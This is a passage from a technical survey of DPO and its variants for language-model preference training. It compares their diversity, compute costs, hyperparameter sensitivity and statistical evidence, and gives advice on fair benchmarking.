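Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose counting the distinct valid answers among $K$ samples and dividing by $K$. They applied this measure to 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched.

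They also give a pairwise version, but as printed it counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that writes the same valid program in 16 of 32 attempts and broken code in the rest would score 0.52, while a model that writes the same valid program every time would score 0. The simple count gives both models 1/32.

Overall, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models had more of this quality-adjusted diversity than SFT models. The preference-tuned models' valid programs included more duplicates, but they produced enough additional valid programs to make up for the duplication. The evidence is weaker for DPO alone, whose advantage over SFT was clear in creative writing but not statistically significant in programming.

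The creative writing score multiplies the two stories' quality ratings by how different they are, so better quality can hide a loss of variety. Two stories that are each rated 0.5 for quality and have a difference of 0.4 score 0.10. If both ratings rise to 0.8 and the difference halves to 0.2, the score rises to 0.13. Reporting quality and variety separately avoids this problem.

Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance first among all answers and then among correct ones only. On IFEval, 83% of the lost diversity was also missing among correct answers, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics. On the coding tests, the share was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. These coding figures may be too low, because measures designed for code showed that Think's correct HumanEval solutions had similar structures.

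Losing variety among correct answers can make it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. Olmo 3 Think, with its reasoning turned off, and another Olmo 3 model each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The other model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

To compare the diversity of two policies, a developer can sample the same number of answers per prompt from each and discard those that fail a fixed standard. Because larger samples contain more repeats, the developer should then draw the same number of acceptable answers at random from each policy and count the distinct ones. The developer should report the share of acceptable answers alongside that count. To measure diversity across prompts, the developer can take one acceptable answer per prompt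 and count recurring names, openings and settings.

When no program can check the answers, people or a model must judge them. A judge that favors familiar text will reject good but unusual answers, so people should read some of the rejected answers before concluding that training has removed only the policy's errors.

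## Testing a variant against plain DPO: cost, tuning and statistics

A variant can beat plain DPO in its own paper because it had more compute, more tuning or a lucky run. Anyone choosing between the two needs to know how much compute and tuning the variant needs, and how large a gain has to be to be unlikely to come from chance.

### What each method costs

Counting passes through the models gives a rough estimate of the compute that training needs. A forward pass computes the probabilities of a response's tokens, and a backward pass computes the gradients, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. For each pair, plain DPO runs the policy forwards and backwards on both responses, which is equivalent to about six forward passes, and runs the reference model forwards on both, which adds two. One epoch on 60,000 pairs therefore takes the equivalent of about 8 × 60,000 = 480,000 forward passes.

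The table extends this estimate to five variants, for 100-token prompts and 300-token responses. It assumes that fDPO trains a reward model a tenth the size of the policy, that fDPO's filter keeps every pair, and that SAPO rewrites 100-token segments. For TIS-DPO, it uses the best version, which needs one ordinary DPO run and one with swapped labels before the main run.

| Method | Models besides the policy | Forward passes by those models, per pair | Tokens generated | Frozen copies in memory while training | Total cost, in forward passes |
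|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Reference | 2 | None | None, if log-probabilities are stored | 480,000 |
| SimPO | None | 0 | None | None | 360,000 |
| AdaDPO | Reference | 2 | None | None, if log-probabilities are stored | 480,000 |
| fDPO | Reference, reward model | 2 by the reference, 2 by the reward model | 18 million | None, but the reward model during filtering | 588,000 |
| SAPO, DPO loss | Reference, averaged copy | 2 by the reference, plus generation | 6 million | 2 | 525,000 |
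| TIS-DPO | Reference, two contrasting models | 2 by the reference, 4 by the contrasting models | None | 1 | 1,680,000 |

The fDPO figure depends on how many pairs the filter removes. If it drops a quarter of them before the first epoch, the total falls to 468,000, slightly less than plain DPO. However, Morimura and colleagues trained fDPO for extra epochs, and each one needs new responses, which raises the total. Using an existing reward model would remove the need to train one.

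fDPO and SAPO will also be slower in practice than their compute totals suggest, because they generate text, and generating tokens one at a time leaves much of the GPU idle.

A developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them only if the reference model and the responses stay fixed. Plain DPO, AdaDPO and fDPO meet this condition. SAPO doesn't, because it keeps generating new rejected responses and, in its main runs, also updates the reference. SPIN and similar methods replace the reference after each round, so each round needs a new pass over the data. Within a single epoch, storing the values saves memory but no computation. Over three epochs, it reduces DPO's compute per pair from the equivalent of 24 forward passes to 20.

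TIS-DPO's KL term needs the reference model's probability for every possible next token at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, storing these for 60,000 pairs would take about 9 terabytes, so the reference model has to stay in memory. Plain DPO needs to store only 120,000 numbers. Leaving out the KL term, which made little difference to TIS-DPO's results, would avoid this.

The share of memory that a frozen copy takes up depends on the training method. With the AdamW optimiser, fully training an 8-billion-parameter model typically requires about 128 GB for weights, gradients and optimiser states, and a frozen copy adds 16 GB. Removing the copy therefore saves about 11%, close to the 10% that Meng and colleagues measured for SimPO. Lambert's estimate that storing the log-probabilities halves peak memory fits set-ups where the weights take up most of the memory. LoRA, which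 trains small matrices added to a frozen model, needs no separate copy, because the same model can serve as the reference with those matrices switched off.

Tuning usually adds more compute than any of these variants does. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that each run takes 3 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 24 to 48 GPU-hours, with 61,135 pairs in their main data set. If plain DPO takes 24 GPU-hours, SimPO saves about 6 and TIS-DPO adds about 60. AdaDPO adds almost nothing per run, but Chen and colleagues tried 16 settings for it and 16 for DPO. At 24 GPU-hours per run, each set of 16 would take 384 GPU-hours.

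### Twenty losses on the same data

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 losses using the same code, data and optimiser. The main test used Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct and preference pairs generated by self-play on GSM8K's training problems. Li ran each loss with five random seeds, then compared each of the other 19 losses with DPO using a t-test that allows unequal variances.

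If none of the 19 losses were better than DPO, 19 independent tests for an improvement, each with a 5% error rate, would still have a 62% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) of producing at least one false win. Some correction is therefore necessary. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, for a p-value threshold of 0.0026. The table gives some of the results.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
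|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

After the correction, no loss beat DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li compares this with a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, in which most published variants did no better than the original when tested under equal conditions. From all the experiments, Li estimates that the choice of loss changes results by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size.

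The test could easily have missed real improvements. If runs of the same loss have a standard deviation of 2 points, then with five runs per loss and a significance threshold of 0.0026, the true difference must be nearly 7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Li's claim that five seeds give the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference is much too optimistic. The results therefore rule out very large gains over DPO on this task, but not gains of 2 or 3 points.

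Li sees no pattern in which kinds of loss did well, but four of the top five (ORPO, DPO-Positive, SPPO and Cal-DPO) do something to control the preferred response's own probability, as well as its lead over the rejected one. It would make sense for this to help on mathematics problems, where likelihood displacement is more likely to favour wrong answers. The ranking is only weak evidence for this, though, and KTO, which also scores each response separately, was close to DPO.

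### Settings and seeds in Li's study

SimPO's poor result is probably due largely to its settings. Li says the 20 losses used their published defaults, but lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5. At Li's settings, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 0.5/0.1 = 5 to meet SimPO's margin, so a typical token in the preferred response must be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected response. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ was between 0.05 and 0.8. With a ratio of 5, SimPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses long after the policy has learned which one is preferred.

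A programming error also affects the seeds. Li's code did not set a seed for the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data, so the component used its default seed of 0 in every run. Runs with different seeds therefore used the same examples in the same order. In the separate comparison across model sizes, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds at 1.5 billion parameters.

An appendix reports that 12 of the losses in the 20-loss comparison each reached the same final value for all five seeds. Yet every loss in the results table has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Li evaluated the models by always choosing the most likely next token, so identical models should have given identical scores. It is therefore unclear what the standard deviations for those 12 losses measure.

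Li fixed the error and retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points instead of 2.3. IPO averaged 52.2%, and its worst run was better than DPO's best. Three runs per method are too few to be conclusive, but a 3-point difference between two standard losses doesn't fit the estimate that the choice of loss changes the result by about 1 point. Li did not retrain ORPO, but if DPO's real spread is as small as in the new runs, a 4-point lead for ORPO would exceed the corrected threshold.

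### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO moved from last place to first. Li reports a strict score for each model, which counts only answers in the expected format, and a flexible score, which also counts answers found elsewhere in the text.

| Training | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
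| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO leads only on the strict score, by 2 points. On the flexible score it comes fourth, 4 points behind DPO. Even the strict lead is weak evidence. With GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points if the scores are treated as independent. The seeds had no effect in these runs either, so each loss effectively had one run. These were also the only models in the main comparison that Li trained with LoRA, but an extra experiment at 3 billion parameters found little difference between LoRA and full training, so LoRA is probably not the cause of the reversal.

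Format mattered even more at 3 billion parameters. DPO raised the strict score from 10.7% to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score from 62.9% to 42.9%. Reporting only the strict score would have made a large loss look like an improvement.

The differences between methods also nearly vanished outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K varied by 19.3 points across SFT, three preference losses and a reinforcement learning method. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same five models differed by at most 0.54 points. On three tests of science questions and common sense, these models and an IPO model differed by at most 0.47 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. Models trained on a broader data set might differ more on other tasks.

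### Eight losses with their own settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided the problem of shared settings by tuning $\beta$ separately for each loss, and usually the learning rate too. They trained their instruction-following models with SFT on UltraChat, a large set of conversations, and then on UltraFeedback. For mathematics they used Qwen 2.5 models and a set of reasoning problems. They ran ORPO's comparison term after a separate SFT stage. Their study also included ASFT, which has two independent terms, one that raises the probability of the preferred response and one that lowers the probability of the rejected response.

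The table gives the best results for Llama 3.1 8B on the two instruction-following benchmarks, and the average accuracy of the Qwen models on six mathematics tests.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
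| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Tuned DPO has the best average on mathematics at both sizes. It is last among the pairwise losses on the other two benchmarks, but only by 1.5 and 2.5 points. ORPO's top score on AlpacaEval 2 also depends on finding the right settings. ORPO averaged 25.7% over its three best settings, while DPO averaged 26.2% over its own. None of the alternatives is clearly better than DPO across these tests.

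The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is more consistent. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked it for the 8B model with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and the actual division gave the largest advantage on all four measures. The p-value for each measure is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can produce. The four measures are not independent evidence, because they come from the same trained models. The results for the 3B model were mixed.

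A tighter comparison keeps the score of each response the same and changes only whether the loss uses the difference between two scores (pairwise) or each score separately (pointwise). ORPO and ASFT allow one such comparison, and the researchers built two more from published formulas. On mathematics with the 14B model, the pairwise versions scored 32.8 against 30.8, 31.6 against 29.2, and 28.4 against 27.5 for the pointwise ones. The pairwise versions also led at 7B, by less than a point in each comparison.

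They also tested their explanation, that pointwise losses use capacity to change the scores of all responses to a prompt together. In a simulation, tiny neural networks learned to rank pairs of responses. When nothing distinguished one prompt from another, all the losses were equally accurate. The researchers then added the same bonus to both responses for half of the prompts, which leaves the correct ranking unchanged. Pointwise losses then did worse in networks with about three hidden units, but not in larger ones. This shows that the mechanism can work, though these networks are far smaller than language models.

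The best $\beta$ varied widely between models and tasks:

| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | Mistral 7B, instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The best $\beta$ for DPO varies by a factor of 33, so a paper that runs DPO only at the usual 0.1 could report a gain over DPO that would disappear with a better $\beta$.

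The tuning was not perfectly equal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried seven values of $\beta$ and one learning rate for SimPO, but six values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO. They also chose the best settings using the benchmarks they report, which favours methods for which they tried more settings.

### What these comparisons leave out

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks. They compared preference training after SFT, without SFT and from an instruction-tuned model. Preference training improved mathematics but did little for complex reasoning, and smaller subsets of the data often gave nearly the full benefit. Li points out that they did not repeat runs with different seeds or correct for multiple tests. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, the study also used one model size and a fixed $\beta$.

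Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments give some support to the finding about smaller data sets. SFT on 5% to 10% of UltraChat (about 10,000 to 20,000 conversations) was enough for later preference training to reach at least 95% of its full score. With less SFT data than that, DPO and IPO generally did better than the other losses.

Jin and colleagues found that plain DPO was more stable and performed better than the other preference losses they tried for text in the style of individual users.

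All of this work mainly compares losses on pairs that exist before training starts. It says little about most of the other methods in this field:

- Neither of the two main comparisons varies the pairs, so data filters such as fDPO and Selective DPO are untested.
- Token-level methods such as TDPO, TIS-DPO and Se-DPO are absent from both.
- SAPO and other methods that generate pairs during training are also absent. Li's list does include SPPO, but as a loss on stored pairs.

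The newer losses for balancing the two responses, including AdaDPO and BPO, are missing too. Even if changing the loss has little effect, changing the data may have a large one. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, replacing the preferred responses while keeping the same loss raised the win rate by over 10 points, far more than the differences between the pairwise losses above.

### Weaknesses of automatic judges

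Most of the instruction-following results depend on a language model's judgement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is sometimes inconsistent and is biased towards long answers. Length control removes only part of that bias, and the version of Arena-Hard they used has no length control, so a variant can score higher on it just by producing longer answers.

The judge may also favor the same kinds of responses as the training data. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and GPT-4 Turbo is the usual judge on AlpacaEval 2. A model trained with a loss that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely, including its quirks, will score higher even if people wouldn't notice an improvement. More data or more seeds can't remove this bias, because it affects every run in the same direction. Using a judge from another model family helps, though different judges may still share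 a bias toward familiar or confident text.

Small benchmarks add random error. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, a raw win rate near 45% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 2.5 points if the errors are independent, and many published gains are smaller than that. Comparing the two models' results prompt by prompt usually reduces the error, since some prompts are difficult for both. Having the judge compare the variant's answer directly with DPO's, instead of comparing each with a third model's answer, is often better still. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because an answer's position can influence the judge's choice.

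People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts. With 400 blind comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, just enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. If a program can check the answers, its score should count for more than the judge's, provided the developer checks for format errors like those in Li's results.

### Running the comparison

Before running the comparison, the developer should choose one main measure and the smallest gain worth having. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever benchmark happens to favour the variant. The prompts used for tuning should not appear in the final test.

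Both methods then get the same number of tuning runs, over ranges that suit each loss. Suppose all settings are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best of 16 settings will look about 3.2 points better than it is, and the best of 4 about 1.9 points better. A method with 16 runs would thus appear to beat an equally good one with 4 by about 1.3 points. Testing the chosen settings on new prompts removes this advantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the ratio of learning rate to $\beta$ had a similar relationship to quality at 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a search on a smaller model can narrow the range for a larger one.

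The variant and plain DPO should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, apart from whatever the variant is meant to change. If the variant needs extra compute, the baseline should be allowed the same amount. TIS-DPO uses about 3.5 times as much compute as plain DPO in the estimate above, so the baseline could train for more epochs or have a wider hyperparameter search. For methods that generate responses or use a reward model, a fair baseline might apply plain DPO to pairs built with the same reward model. A simple control would also help show whether the variant's key component matters. This could be a random subset for a filter, a constant multiplier for an adaptive weight, or shuffled weights for a token-level method.

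The number of seeds depends on how much runs vary. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the smallest interesting gain is $d$, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level requires roughly

$$n\approx 16\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each method. With $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, that is 4 runs, and in practice 5 or 6, because the formula is slightly too low for small numbers. With $s = 2$ and $d = 1$, it is 64. Before relying on any of them, the developer should check that two seeds give a different order of examples and different final models. Identical scores to the last decimal place are a warning that the seed has no effect.

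Testing several variants requires a correction for multiple comparisons. At Li's threshold for 19 tests, the 16 in the formula becomes about 30, so each comparison needs nearly twice as many runs. Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same protection against false wins. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A plan that takes less compute is to screen many variants with one or two runs each, then repeat only the best one or two against DPO with new seeds and new prompts, leaving the screening runs out of the final test.

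For open-ended answers, the results should include the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length. If the variant wins only when its answers are longer, a useful further test is to ask both models for answers of a fixed length. Gorbatovski and colleagues also plot quality against KL divergence from the starting model. This can show whether a variant achieves higher quality than DPO at the same divergence or simply moves further from the starting model at the chosen settings.

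Developers should also test the final models outside the training task. For a model trained on mathematics, these tests might cover general knowledge, instruction following, refusals of unsafe requests and the diversity of its answers. The tests should use a model of the size the developer plans to release, since rankings of small models may not hold at that size.

A modest version of this procedure, with 16 tuning runs and 5 final runs for each of two methods, takes 42 runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours at 24 GPU-hours per run. A developer without that much compute can still tune $\beta$ and the learning rate for plain DPO, which is probably a better use of limited compute than one untuned run of a new variant.
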